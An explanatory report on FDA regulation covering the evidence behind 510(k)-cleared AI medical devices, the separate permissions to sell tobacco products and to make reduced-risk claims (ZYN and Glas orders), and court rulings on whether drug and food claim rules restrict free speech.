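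A 510(k) applicant compares its device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company has to show that the new device is as safe and effective and doesn't raise different kinds of safety questions. Laboratory measurements or tests on stored data can be enough. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a company can sell a product even if nobody ran a clinical trial on any device in a long chain of predicates. Of the AI devices covered by *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and 8.6% had a formal trial. For most of the rest, the manufacturer had analysed existing patient data.

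For each new type of device that comes through De Novo, FDA writes special controls, such as particular performance tests. The first manufacturer pays a higher fee than the competitors who later use its device as their predicate.

Device authorisations are also specific to the product. The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. This is awkward for software, which developers update often. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* examined 69 AI products for reading medical images and found that companies had resubmitted eight of them to FDA under the same name after improving them. FDA can now approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the company make the listed changes without another submission.

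FDA can require follow-up studies as a condition of a PMA, and can withdraw the approval after notice and a chance to be heard. Taking back a 510(k) clearance can be harder. FDA cleared a knee implant called Menaflex in 2008, then decided the clearance was a mistake and rescinded it. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not use its general power to correct errors to rescind the clearance and should have used the procedure for reclassifying a device.

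### 1,357 AI devices and 34 registered trials

Because a 510(k) rests on similarity to an existing device, a cleared device may never have been tested for whether it helps patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They included every AI-enabled device FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, using the agency's database and a catalogue kept by US radiologists.

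They then looked for trials in three steps. A program searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for each device's name with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". Another program collected trial registration numbers from FDA's public summaries of 510(k) decisions, and the researchers checked these by hand. Finally, they searched PubMed again for papers that cited those registrations.

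| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign rather than a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness, a hospital stay or quality of life. Twenty-five trials had 500 participants or fewer, and companies sponsored 32. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

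The headline numbers call for some caution. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, but their table classes four as retrospective. They could not open every FDA summary and did not systematically search for unregistered studies. Companies may also hold results they have never published.

The search probably also missed some registered trials. Trials that start after clearance, or that independent researchers run, may never appear in FDA's decision summary. MASAI, a randomised trial of AI support in Swedish breast screening, enrolled more than 80,000 women and used software that FDA has cleared. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite it in their introduction, but their table includes no single-country trial from outside the United States. The true number of devices with good evidence is therefore likely to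 be higher than three, though only a great many missed trials would change the overall picture.

The study also has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show whether AI products are worse than other devices that took the same route. A missing trial does not mean that FDA broke its own rules. The law requires a company that applies for a 510(k) to show that its scan-reading software is equivalent to an earlier product, but not that patients live longer when doctors use either one.

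## Two separate permissions for tobacco: one to sell, one to make health claims

No tobacco product is safe, so none could meet the standard that FDA applies to drugs. When Congress gave FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, it chose not to ban products that millions of people were already addicted to, partly because a ban would have fostered a black market. The federal appeals court in Washington explained in *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration* (D.C. Cir. 2019) that Congress instead took the existing market as a baseline and made companies show that new products would not leave the public worse off.

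Under section 910 of the Act, FDA decides whether a company may sell a new tobacco product. Congress created a second permission in section 911, under which FDA decides whether the company may sell a product with a claim that it is less harmful than other tobacco products. Anyone who takes "marketing authorisation" to mean permission to advertise confuses these two decisions. A company can get the first permission years before the second.

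### The test for selling

The U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products* defines a tobacco product as new if it was not on the US market as of 15 February 2007, or if its maker has modified it since. Cigarettes that were on sale by then and have not changed need no FDA order to be sold. The maker of a new product must either show that the product is close enough to an older one or go through a full review.

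In a full review, FDA asks whether allowing the sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It has to weigh the risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. Under the statute, it must specifically consider whether current users would become more or less likely to stop and whether non-users would become more or less likely to start.

Suppose a nicotine pouch does a tenth of the harm of smoking. If 100,000 smokers switch to it completely, they avoid the harm of 90,000 smokers. The public still gains if 500,000 people who would otherwise have avoided tobacco take up the pouch, because they add the harm of 50,000 smokers, but it loses if a million do, because they add the harm of 100,000. FDA does not apply a formula this simple, but the example shows why a product much safer than cigarettes can fail the test, and why the agency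 asks so many questions about teenagers.

FDA must refuse an application if there is "a lack of a showing" that the sale would be appropriate, so the company has to prove its case. FDA must also refuse if the factory doesn't follow the required practices or the proposed labelling is misleading. The statute calls for well-controlled studies "when appropriate" but lets FDA rely on other valid scientific evidence, which gives it more discretion than it has with drugs. FDA is supposed to decide within 180 days.

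### The test for claiming lower risk

The U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products* defines a modified risk product by what the company communicates about it. A product qualifies if its label, labelling or advertising states or implies that it is less harmful than another tobacco product, or that it contains less of a substance or none of it. A product also qualifies if these materials use the words "light", "mild" or "low", or if the manufacturer takes any other action "directed to consumers" that would reasonably lead them to believe either claim, which could include giving a television interview.

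Section 911 is nevertheless written as a rule about selling. It prohibits introducing a modified risk product into interstate commerce without an order, and section 301(pp) makes doing so an offence. A company with a marketing order may therefore ship a tin of pouches with no health claim, but shipping the same pouches becomes unlawful if the company advertises them as safer than cigarettes without a modified risk order.

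| What the company tells customers | Permission it needs | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about lower risk or exposure | Marketing order, if the product is new | Sale is appropriate for the protection of the public health |
| The product contains less of a harmful substance, or none | Modified risk order for an exposure claim, plus a marketing order if the product is new | The reduction is substantial, less disease or death is reasonably likely to follow, and customers will not take the claim as proof of lower risk |
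| The product carries a lower risk of disease | Modified risk order for a risk claim, plus a marketing order if the product is new | The product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the whole population |
| The product helps people quit smoking | Approval as a drug or device | The product is safe and effective for that use |

The rule for exposure claims exists because tobacco diseases take decades to appear. A company can use it only if meeting the test for a risk claim would require long-term studies of disease in large populations. FDA authorised exposure claims in 2021 for VLN, a brand of reduced-nicotine cigarettes. According to *FDA Authorizes Modified Risk Claims for ZYN Nicotine Pouches*, a commentary by the law firm Keller and Heckman, the agency also required prominent wording explaining that less nicotine does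 not mean safer.

Applicants for a modified risk order must give FDA all their research on the product's health effects, including unfavourable results. FDA must publish the application without its trade secrets, invite comments and consult an advisory committee of scientists. A modified risk order has a time limit, whereas section 910 sets no expiry date for a marketing order.

### ZYN between January 2025 and June 2026

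ZYN is a brand of nicotine pouches, small fibre packets that users place between the gum and the lip. Its owner, Swedish Match, is a subsidiary of Philip Morris International. Swedish Match applied on 4 March 2020 for permission to sell 20 versions, according to FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), and received it on 16 January 2025. In April 2024, while waiting for that decision, it filed a separate application for permission to make a health claim.

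When FDA announced the January 2025 orders, it said that the pouches pose a lower risk of cancer and other serious conditions than cigarettes and most smokeless tobacco. It also warned that Swedish Match could not make reduced-risk claims without another application. For more than 17 months, the company therefore could not tell its customers what FDA had told the public about the pouches' risks. Even quoting the announcement in an advertisement would probably have counted as a claim of lower risk.

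On 30 June 2026, the FDA authorised Swedish Match to advertise that using ZYN instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of lung cancer, mouth cancer, heart disease, stroke, chronic bronchitis and emphysema (FDA, 2026).

| What Swedish Match might do | 16 January 2025 to 29 June 2026 | Since 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the 20 pouches to adults aged 21 and over | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advertise them to adults without health claims | Allowed, within FDA's limits on audiences | Allowed, within the same limits |
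| Claim a lower risk of the six diseases than from cigarettes | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Claim that ZYN helps people quit smoking | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tell consumers that FDA has approved ZYN | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A paper in a scientific journal does not obviously fit the wording of section 911, because it is addressed to researchers rather than consumers. Sending copies to customers could fit that wording.

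In the letter authorising the claim, *Modified Risk Granted Orders* (2026), FDA reminded Swedish Match that the conditions of the January 2025 orders still apply. FDA also responded to the company's plan to use testimonials, saying that if a customer's story presents ZYN as a treatment for tobacco dependence, the pouches stop being modified risk products and fall under other parts of the Act. Companies that sell nicotine gum and patches for quitting have had to get them approved as drugs.

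Few people have used pouches long enough to develop the diseases the ZYN claim mentions, so the case for the claim relied mainly on studies of snus, a Swedish oral tobacco (HCPLive, 2026). Swedish Match already had a similar permission for its General snus, which FDA authorised for sale in 2015 and for a risk claim in 2019. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) objected that the law requires a separate analysis of each product, and that the snus decisions should not determine the outcome for ZYN.

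The comparison with snus is reasonable for toxicity, since FDA had found that ZYN contains substantially lower amounts of harmful substances than snus. It is less informative about behaviour, which matters because the statutory test concerns the product as people actually use it. A smoker who adds pouches to a daily pack of cigarettes gains little. In its letter, FDA requires the company to study how many ZYN users also smoke, how many switch completely, how many are under 21, and whether users understand that they must stop smoking to reduce their risk.

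The order expires after five years unless FDA renews it, and it covers only the 20 products it lists. In August 2026 FDA (2026) authorised the sale of 11 stronger pouches under the name ZYN ULTRA, which are not on that list. Swedish Match may sell them, but it has no order allowing it to make the health claim about them. The authorised claim uses only the name "ZYN", so customers could easily assume it applies to both ranges.

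### The Glas order of 5 May 2026

Glas applied to sell its mango, blueberry and two menthol pods on 21 July 2021. FDA took 1,749 days to decide, nearly ten times the statutory limit. Some of that time went on correspondence about deficiencies. FDA sent letters in April 2023 and August 2024, and Glas asked for an extension before answering the second. In January 2026 Glas wrote to FDA to complain of unreasonable delay.

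The mango and blueberry pods were the first e-cigarette products in flavours other than tobacco and menthol to win authorisation through this route, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors* (2026). Because such flavours appeal to teenagers, FDA had generally expected makers to show an offsetting benefit, with the flavoured products helping adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. Glas had run a three-month trial in which 400 smokers with no plans to quit were randomly assigned to its flavoured, menthol or tobacco pods, or to a rival's tobacco-flavoured product that FDA had already authorised.

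| Product | Stopped smoking completely |
|---|---|
| Glas tobacco pods | 21% |
| Glas menthol pods | 21% |
| Glas mango and blueberry pods | 13% |
| Rival's tobacco-flavoured product | 11% |

In each Glas group, 45% or 46% of participants at least halved the number of cigarettes they smoked. The fruit flavours gave no extra benefit on either main measure, and fewer people who used them quit. The device's lock seems to have persuaded FDA. Users have to verify their age with a government-issued ID and pair the device with a phone, and an app runs random biometric checks to confirm that the registered user is the one vaping. If few teenagers can use a product, a smaller benefit to adults is enough for the public to gain overall.

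The same balancing explains why a permission to sell includes so many rules on advertising. Who sees the advertisements affects who uses the pods, and so whether selling them protects public health. FDA told Glas in its letter that it could not have issued the orders without these restrictions.

For online sales, Glas must use an independent service to check each customer's age and identity against sources such as public records. It must put similar checks on its own website and use the age controls that social media platforms provide. Paid online advertisements may go only to people whose age has been verified, and a profile inferred from browsing history alone is not enough. On television and radio, at least 85% of a programme's audience must be 21 or over, and children must make up a smaller share than average. FDA noted that no broadcast television network currently accepts tobacco advertising.

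In the letter, FDA recommended that Glas avoid influencers and keep shop displays away from toys and sweets, but did not require either. If Glas does pay an influencer, it must make sure that viewers are told about the payment.

Every year Glas must report its sales by region and type of shop, and any information it has on buyers' ages and tobacco use. It has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected health problem. The ZYN letter of June 2026 also requires 30-day notices of promotional material, which let FDA comment on the material but not veto it. FDA authorised one sentence about ZYN's risks and left the rest of the advertising to the company, subject to those notices.

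### Why neither company can say "FDA approved"

Both letters warn the company not to tell consumers that FDA has approved its products. The ban comes from section 301(tt) of the Act, which applies only to tobacco. According to the U.S. Code, it covers any statement, express or implied, that would lead consumers to believe one of four things:

- FDA has approved the product.
- FDA considers it safe for consumers to use.
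- FDA endorses it.
- The product is safe or less harmful because FDA regulates or inspects it, or because it complies with FDA's rules.

A statement of this kind is an offence and makes the product misbranded. The rule does not expressly stop a company from mentioning its marketing order, but the company could break the rule by using the order in an advertisement to suggest an endorsement.

A modified risk order lets Swedish Match tell customers that ZYN is less risky than cigarettes, because the company has given FDA evidence for that claim. The order does not lift the ban on presenting FDA's decision as a reason to trust the product.

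### Withdrawal and suspension

FDA must withdraw a marketing order if it finds that sale of the product is no longer appropriate for the protection of the public health. In the Glas letter, FDA said this could happen if, for example, use by young people rose or fewer smokers switched than expected. A company can therefore lose its order even if it has met every condition.

Other grounds for withdrawal include a false statement of a material fact in the application, repeated failure to keep required records, and failure to correct problems with a factory or label after a written warning. FDA must give the company notice and the chance of an informal hearing, and the company then has 30 days to ask a court to review the withdrawal.

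Temporary suspension is for urgent cases. FDA must suspend sales if it finds a reasonable probability that a product would cause serious harm or death "greater than ordinarily caused by tobacco products on the market". This standard is hard to meet because the market includes cigarettes, though a pod that exploded might meet it. FDA must offer the company a hearing before suspending sales, which a drug company may not get in an emergency.

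A modified risk order has its own grounds for withdrawal. FDA must withdraw it if the company fails to carry out the required studies or if the claim is no longer valid. Because the claim compares the product with others, it could become invalid if those other products change, even if the product itself does not. If FDA withdrew only ZYN's modified risk order, Swedish Match could still sell the pouches under the January 2025 orders, but without the claim.

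### The challenge in *Nicopure*

In 2016 FDA brought e-cigarettes under the tobacco rules. Nicopure Labs, which made and distributed e-cigarettes, and the trade group Right to Be Smoke-Free Coalition sued FDA. They lost in the trial court in 2017 and in the appeals court in December 2019.

The companies argued that FDA should have created an easier route to authorisation for e-cigarettes because they are less risky than cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit replied that Congress, not FDA, had imposed the authorisation requirement, and that the companies were assuming what they were supposed to prove. Their other two arguments relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

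The companies objected that section 911 stopped them from making truthful statements, such as that a product contained no tar, until FDA agreed. They argued that adult smokers wanted this information and might switch to something less deadly if they had it. They said the government had less restrictive options. It could require disclaimers, or it could make companies keep evidence for their claims and it could take action against false claims afterwards. They also noted that the Act lets makers of chewing tobacco use the words "smoke-free" without review.

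The court rejected this for two independent reasons. One was that FDA may use a seller's words to decide what kind of product the seller is offering. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), the same court had held that a plant extract sold as a supplement needed approval as a drug once its seller claimed that it treated a disease. Selling an e-cigarette as safer without an FDA order allowing that claim is likewise illegal, and the First Amendment does not protect speech that proposes an illegal sale.

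This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the claim is unprotected only if the sale is illegal, and only the claim makes the sale illegal. The companies similarly argued that FDA was regulating the message itself. The court answered that the same had been true of the plant extract, which its seller could lawfully have sold without the claim.

The court also held that even if section 911 does restrict speech, it passes the test for regulating commercial speech, because the government had a substantial interest, the rule directly advanced it, and the fit between the two was reasonable. The judges relied heavily on the history of tobacco advertising. Many smokers had believed that "light" and "low tar" cigarettes were less harmful, which reduced their motivation to quit. Congress had considered disclaimers and found that people misread comparative claims even when an explanation was attached.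 Enforcement after the fact would require the government to test a long list of chemicals, and some customers would already be addicted by the time it proved a claim false. The court treated the word "smokeless" differently because it had described chewing tobacco for decades.

The court understated what the Act restricts when it wrote that section 911 keeps only misleading claims off the market. FDA must also find that the product will benefit the population as a whole. In the ZYN decision, FDA concluded separately that the claim was accurate, that consumers understood it and that using it would benefit public health. Another claim could satisfy the first two conditions and still fail because it would attract too many people who had never smoked. The court answered that such a claim may misrepresent the product's benefit to the public, but this is unconvincing if the company has described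 only the risk to an individual smoker. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the challengers, reports in its notice *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. FDA* (2019) that the trial court acknowledged a "clear restriction on truthful and non-misleading speech" before upholding the rule.

The companies had a weaker case against the ban on free samples. They argued that samples are expression because smokers learn from them about flavours and how a device performs. The court called this an "extraordinary argument" that would turn every commercial transaction into speech, since a family also learns about a breakfast cereal by eating it. Congress had banned free samples to keep them away from children, not to suppress a message. The judges compared the ban to ordinary price regulation because a company may still offer an e-cigarette at any price except zero. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh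 Conspiracy thought the price comparison so clear that he would have been shocked if any judge had disagreed.

Companies can still sell sample kits, and shops can let customers touch, hold and smell the products. Chewing tobacco is again an exception, as companies may give it away in certain adults-only venues. The court accepted this difference because e-cigarettes are more fashionable among teenagers and easier to conceal, and because Congress had years of experience with young people's use of chewing tobacco but no comparable experience with e-cigarettes.

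## How FDA law treats advertising, claims and scientific publication

Section 911 applies only to tobacco. FDA uses more general rules to control what sellers say about drugs and devices. A seller's claims can show that a product is a drug and therefore needs approval. After approval, the company's labelling and advertisements must stay within what FDA approved. During trials, the company may not promote the product.

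### How a claim can turn a food into a drug

The Act defines a drug largely by its purpose. A drug is any article intended to diagnose, cure, relieve, treat or prevent disease, and the definition of a device has similar wording. A product's intended use is the purpose for which the seller offers it. FDA says in its guidance for drug and device companies, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), that it can infer this purpose from labels, advertising, promotional claims and "any other relevant source". Under a 2021 rule, FDA does not treat a company as intending a new use just because the company knows that doctors use its approved product that way.

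In February 2010 FDA sent warning letters to 16 food companies, mostly about nutrition claims (Soltis, 2010, *Cracking Down on Claims*). One letter went to Diamond Food, a Californian company that sold shelled walnuts. Its website cited studies suggesting that omega-3 fatty acids from walnuts could reduce cholesterol and help prevent heart disease, strokes and certain cancers. According to the website, the fatty acids might also relieve arthritis and "even fight depression and other mental illnesses". A blog post, *The following is excerpted from an FDA letter to Diamond Foods* (2010), reproduces the passage.

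FDA inferred from these claims that Diamond meant its walnuts to prevent and treat disease, which made them drugs. They were also *new* drugs, because experts did not generally recognise walnuts as safe and effective for those conditions. FDA concluded that Diamond could not lawfully sell the walnuts with those claims because it had no approved application, as Quality Assurance Magazine's *Did you know* reported.

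Diamond could have lawfully sold the same walnuts if its website had not mentioned disease, and it did not need a clinical trial to comply with the law. The company said it expected to make any required changes to its packaging and website, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Changes Course on Food Labeling*.

Food companies can make some claims about disease without their products being legally treated as drugs. A 1990 law lets FDA authorise "health claims" about the relationship between a nutrient and a disease. In 2004 FDA agreed not to object to a cautiously worded claim that eating walnuts may reduce the risk of coronary heart disease. Diamond went well beyond that wording on its website and made claims about several other diseases.

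### Why the court accepted this in *Whitaker*

Julian Whitaker, a doctor, wanted to sell saw palmetto, an extract from a dwarf palm, as a dietary supplement. His proposed label said that 320 mg a day may improve urine flow and reduce night-time urination in men with a mildly enlarged prostate. He and others asked FDA to authorise this as a health claim. FDA refused because the claim was about treating a disease that customers already had, and the agency allowed health claims only for reducing the risk of getting a disease.

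The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004). Judge Stephen Williams acknowledged that the statutory definitions of a drug and a health claim overlap. He found none of FDA's reasons for separating treatment from prevention to be a "knock-down argument", but he deferred to the agency because its reading of an ambiguous statute was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) but left earlier rulings in place. A court considering the question for the first time today might draw the line between supplements and drugs differently.

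The constitutional part of the decision did not depend on deference. The trial court had held that the First Amendment did not protect Whitaker's label, because selling saw palmetto with that label was unlawful. Whitaker objected that this reasoning was circular, the same problem that later appeared in *Nicopure*, and Williams agreed that, put this way, the reasoning looked "completely circular".

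Williams then restated the argument to avoid the circularity. He assumed, and Whitaker did not dispute, that the government may require testing before anyone sells a drug. Whether saw palmetto is a drug depends on what its seller intends it for, and the seller's claims are evidence of that intention. The First Amendment does not stop a court from using speech as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court had upheld a longer sentence for a man who chose an assault victim by race, even though prosecutors used his own words to prove his motive. FDA could therefore use Whitaker's label to show that he planned to sell an unapproved drug.

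### Advertising a product that FDA has authorised

Once FDA has approved a prescription drug, the company may advertise it, but under FDA's advertising regulation, 21 CFR 202.1, the advertisements may not suggest a use that is missing from the approved labelling. They must also give a fair balance of benefits and risks. The company sends FDA its promotional material when the material is first used, so the agency often does not see an advertisement before the public does.

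FDA shares oversight of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general law against deceptive business practices. Under an agreement between the two agencies, the FTC takes the lead on advertising for over-the-counter drugs and most devices, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

A company may advertise information that is not in the labelling if it is consistent with the labelling. FDA has separate guidance on such information, which covers only approved or cleared uses. If FDA approved the Ohio company's drug for migraine in adults, the company could advertise sound new data on how quickly the drug works in those patients, but it could not present the drug as a treatment for children or for back pain.

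Advertising the drug for back pain would be off-label promotion, which the Act does not expressly forbid. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA*, describes the two theories the government uses against it. Under the first, the promotion shows that the company intends a new use, and the drug is an unapproved new drug for that use. A device promoted this way counts as adulterated. Under the second, the product is misbranded, for example because its labelling lacks adequate directions for the promoted use.

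Under the theory about directions, the company cannot comply simply by printing instructions for treating back pain, because FDA must approve any new use on the labelling. It can apply for approval of that use or stop promoting it. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for back pain.

### Promotion during clinical trials

Until FDA approves the Ohio company's migraine drug, 21 CFR 312.7 bars the company and its investigators from representing the drug as safe or effective for migraine "in a promotional context", or promoting it in any other way. They also may not sell it commercially, test-market it, or unduly prolong a trial once the results seem good enough to support an application.

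For devices, 21 CFR 812.7 contains similar bans. It also bars a company from commercialising an experimental device by charging participants or investigators more than it needs to recover the costs of research, development, manufacture and handling. Without these limits, a company could use the research exemption to start selling early, beginning with trial participants.

FDA also wrote into the drug rule that the ban is not meant to restrict the "full exchange of scientific information concerning the drug", including findings in "scientific or lay media". The company can therefore give its results to a newspaper as well as a journal.

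Companies still have to word their claims carefully. The Ohio company could announce that patients who took its drug had two fewer migraine days a month than patients who took a placebo. If it called the drug a safe and effective new treatment for migraine, FDA could call that promotion. Press releases often cause difficulty because a company with public shareholders may have to disclose important trial results, and investors, doctors and future patients all read the same announcement.

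### What researchers and companies can publish without permission

People are free to publish journal articles about a drug whether or not FDA has approved it and whether or not the results favour it. A company that helps write an article doesn't need FDA's agreement either, although the journal will have its own rules on disclosing who paid for the work.

Similarly, under a long-standing policy, FDA does not treat a company's truthful presentation at a planned session of a scientific conference as evidence that the company intends an unapproved use, as long as the setting is not promotional. The policy does not cover the exhibition hall, where companies choose their own material. FDA recommends that companies separate promotion of approved uses from scientific information about unapproved uses by putting them in different parts of the booth.

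The 2007 law that required companies to post trial results on the public registry also expressly provides that a properly submitted entry about an unapproved use is not evidence of a new intended use. The entry does not count as labelling and cannot make the product misbranded. Without that provision, a company that posted results as the law required could have created evidence against itself.

People who sell nothing face even less risk. If a nutrition scientist writes that walnuts protect against heart disease, her article isn't evidence of what Diamond intends, and Diamond can keep selling walnuts. But FDA can use her conclusion as evidence against the company if Diamond prints it on its packets.

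### The same article in a sales representative's hands

Suppose a company sells a drug that FDA has approved for epilepsy, and researchers run a trial in which the drug also prevents migraines. The researchers are free to publish the trial in a medical journal. But if a company sales representative takes the article to a neurologist, FDA may take that as a sign that the company is now selling the drug for migraine.

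FDA's January 2025 guidance describes conditions under which the agency does not intend to use such a visit, by itself, as evidence of a new intended use. The study must be scientifically sound, and later research must not have refuted it. The article should come from a peer-reviewed journal with an independent publisher, and the representative should provide the full article.

When the company gives the doctor the article, it should also explain that FDA has not approved the drug for migraine and that the drug's safety and effectiveness for that use are not established. It should disclose the drug's serious risks, any authors the company employed or paid, and any sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion.

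| What happens to the migraine article | How FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| The researchers publish it in a journal | They need no permission |
| A company scientist presents the findings in a planned conference session | Not evidence of a new intended use, if the talk is truthful and the setting is not promotional |
| A sales representative gives a doctor the full article and the recommended warnings, apart from any sales material | Not evidence of a new intended use by itself |
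| The representative attaches the article to a brochure about epilepsy | Outside the policy, so FDA may use it as evidence |
| The representative adds a company leaflet that calls the drug the best option for migraine patients | Outside the policy, so FDA may use it as evidence |

The company may also write its own summaries of the article, but FDA is stricter about these because no independent editor has checked them. The policy does not cover summaries that use celebrity endorsements, jingles, gifts or emotional appeals. FDA cites research showing that sales techniques can influence doctors regardless of the quality of the information.

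FDA also has a good example of how a sincere, widely shared belief can harm patients. Doctors once thought that suppressing minor irregular heartbeats with drugs would help people survive after a heart attack, and published sources recommended the drugs. When the National Institutes of Health tested this in a controlled trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at about two and a half times the rate of those who did not. A sales representative could have handed out the earlier articles in good faith. This shows why weak evidence is dangerous, but not that doctors are better off without sound studies of unapproved uses.

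The guidance is not binding, so a company that departs from it does not automatically break the law. In March 2026, FDA still marked it as not for current implementation, because the White House budget office had not yet approved the guidance's requests for information from companies. The guidance applies only to products that already have an authorised use. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) points out that it does not cover statements about products that FDA has never approved, so the Ohio company could not rely on it before approval.

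### The free-speech cases

Drug companies often cite two Supreme Court decisions from this century that struck down restrictions on drug marketing as violations of the First Amendment. Neither case concerned the requirement to get a drug approved.

*Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002) was about compounding, in which a pharmacist mixes a drug for a particular patient. Congress had exempted compounded drugs from approval on the condition that pharmacies did not advertise particular ones. The government argued that this kept compounding small, since a pharmacy would need advertising to sell on an industrial scale. The Court accepted that protecting the approval system was an important aim, but held the condition unconstitutional by five votes to four because the government could have limited the scale of production directly, for instance by capping the amount a pharmacy made. The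 government had not argued that the advertisements were misleading or proposed anything illegal, so the Court did not have to consider the reasoning that later decided *Whitaker*.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law on pharmacy records that show what each doctor prescribes. Drug companies buy these records to tailor their representatives' visits to doctors. The law barred their sale or use for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses, such as research. The Court held that the First Amendment protects speech in aid of pharmaceutical marketing, and that Vermont had to meet a demanding standard because its law singled out both a message and the people delivering it. The case did not involve FDA or unapproved uses, but the ruling helps drug companies argue that rules on off-label promotion are unconstitutional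 for the same reason.

A federal appeals court accepted a version of that argument in *United States v. Caronia* (2d Cir. 2012). Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a drug FDA had approved for symptoms of narcolepsy. A doctor working with the government recorded him promoting it for other conditions, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce. The court threw out the conviction by two votes to one, holding that the government cannot prosecute drug companies and their representatives under the Act simply for speech that promotes a lawful off-label use of an approved drug.

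The majority thought prosecutors had treated Caronia's words as the crime itself. It left open whether they could have used the same words as evidence of what the drug was for. Its ruling did not protect false or misleading claims. The dissenting judge, Debra Ann Livingston, believed the government had used the words as evidence, and warned that the majority's reasoning threatened the foundations of drug regulation.

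The government did not appeal the *Caronia* decision. Rawson's *The Consequences of Caronia* attributes this partly to concern about the Supreme Court's broad reading of the First Amendment. Harvard Medical School professor Jerry Avorn later wrote that the decision potentially called into question FDA's right to regulate any of a company's promotional claims, according to RAPS's *High-profile court decisions*. The holding was narrower than that and concerned prosecution for promoting a drug that FDA had already approved for at least one use.

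The drug company Amarin relied on *Caronia* when it sued FDA in the federal trial court in Manhattan. FDA had approved its drug Vascepa for patients with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. A trial showed that the drug also lowered triglycerides in patients with less extreme levels, but FDA doubted that this would prevent heart attacks and refused to add the use to the labelling. In *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. FDA* (2015), the court granted the company preliminary relief, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Loses Battle to Limit Truthful, Non-Misleading Off-Label Promotion of Approved Drugs* describes. The court held that FDA could not bring a misbranding case over truthful promotional speech alone.

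The judge reviewed each of Amarin's proposed statements and required changes to some. He also warned that a statement can become misleading as new research appears. The parties settled in 2016, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

In *United States v. Facteau* (2023), another appeals court, the First Circuit, came closer to Livingston's view. Two executives had sold a sinus device that FDA had cleared for use with salt water, while intending doctors to use it to deliver a steroid. The court upheld their convictions and ruled that using speech "merely as evidence" of intent raises no First Amendment concern. Steptoe notes that the trial judge, who had also let the convictions stand, wrote that the whole scheme "needs to be rethought". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

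*Caronia* and *Facteau* do not flatly contradict each other, because the Second Circuit never ruled on the use of speech as evidence. But together they give prosecutors a strong reason to describe every case as an unlawful sale, with the sales pitch as proof of the company's purpose.

### Vanda's lawsuit and the food-label ruling of 2026

In April 2025, Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued FDA in a federal court in Texas over the limits on off-label promotion. FDA had approved Vanda's drug Hetlioz for certain sleep disorders but had repeatedly refused to approve it for jet lag. Vanda wanted to send doctors three peer-reviewed studies of the drug's effect on jet lag, with its own summaries. It also objected to the warning in the January 2025 guidance that a drug's safety and effectiveness for an unapproved use "has not been established". Vanda believed its studies had established both, and argued that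 the government was forcing it to state an opinion it did not hold.

FDA called its guidance "speech-enabling", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Discourages Off-Label Guidance Suits as Challenges To Entire Approval Authority*. That is fair in that a company following the guidance faces less risk than it would with none. But Vanda had a point about the warning, because readers could take "established" as a judgment about the science. FDA could avoid most of that problem by recommending a sentence about its own decision, for example that it reviewed the drug for jet lag and declined to approve it.

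Vanda and FDA later agreed to settle several disputes. Vanda agreed to drop a lawsuit over its request to add jet lag to the Hetlioz label, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*. The settlement makes this dispute less likely to produce a ruling on off-label speech.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court revived a First Amendment case about food labels. Ketan Vakil's company sells products for people with digestive problems, and he wants to label them "low-FODMAP", meaning low in certain carbohydrates that some people digest poorly. He and a customer sued FDA and the Department of Agriculture for forbidding this. The case can now go ahead, according to *Major Ruling in Favor of True Food Labels* (2026) from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that supports the challenge. The court did not decide whether FDA must allow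 the labels.

### Is a ban that depends on claims a ban on speech?

If two companies ship walnuts from the same orchard, and one labels its packets "walnuts" while the other labels them "walnuts cure arthritis", only the second is shipping an unapproved new drug. Because the label is the only difference, critics of FDA's approach conclude that the law punishes the words, even though the statute is worded as a ban on introducing a product into commerce.

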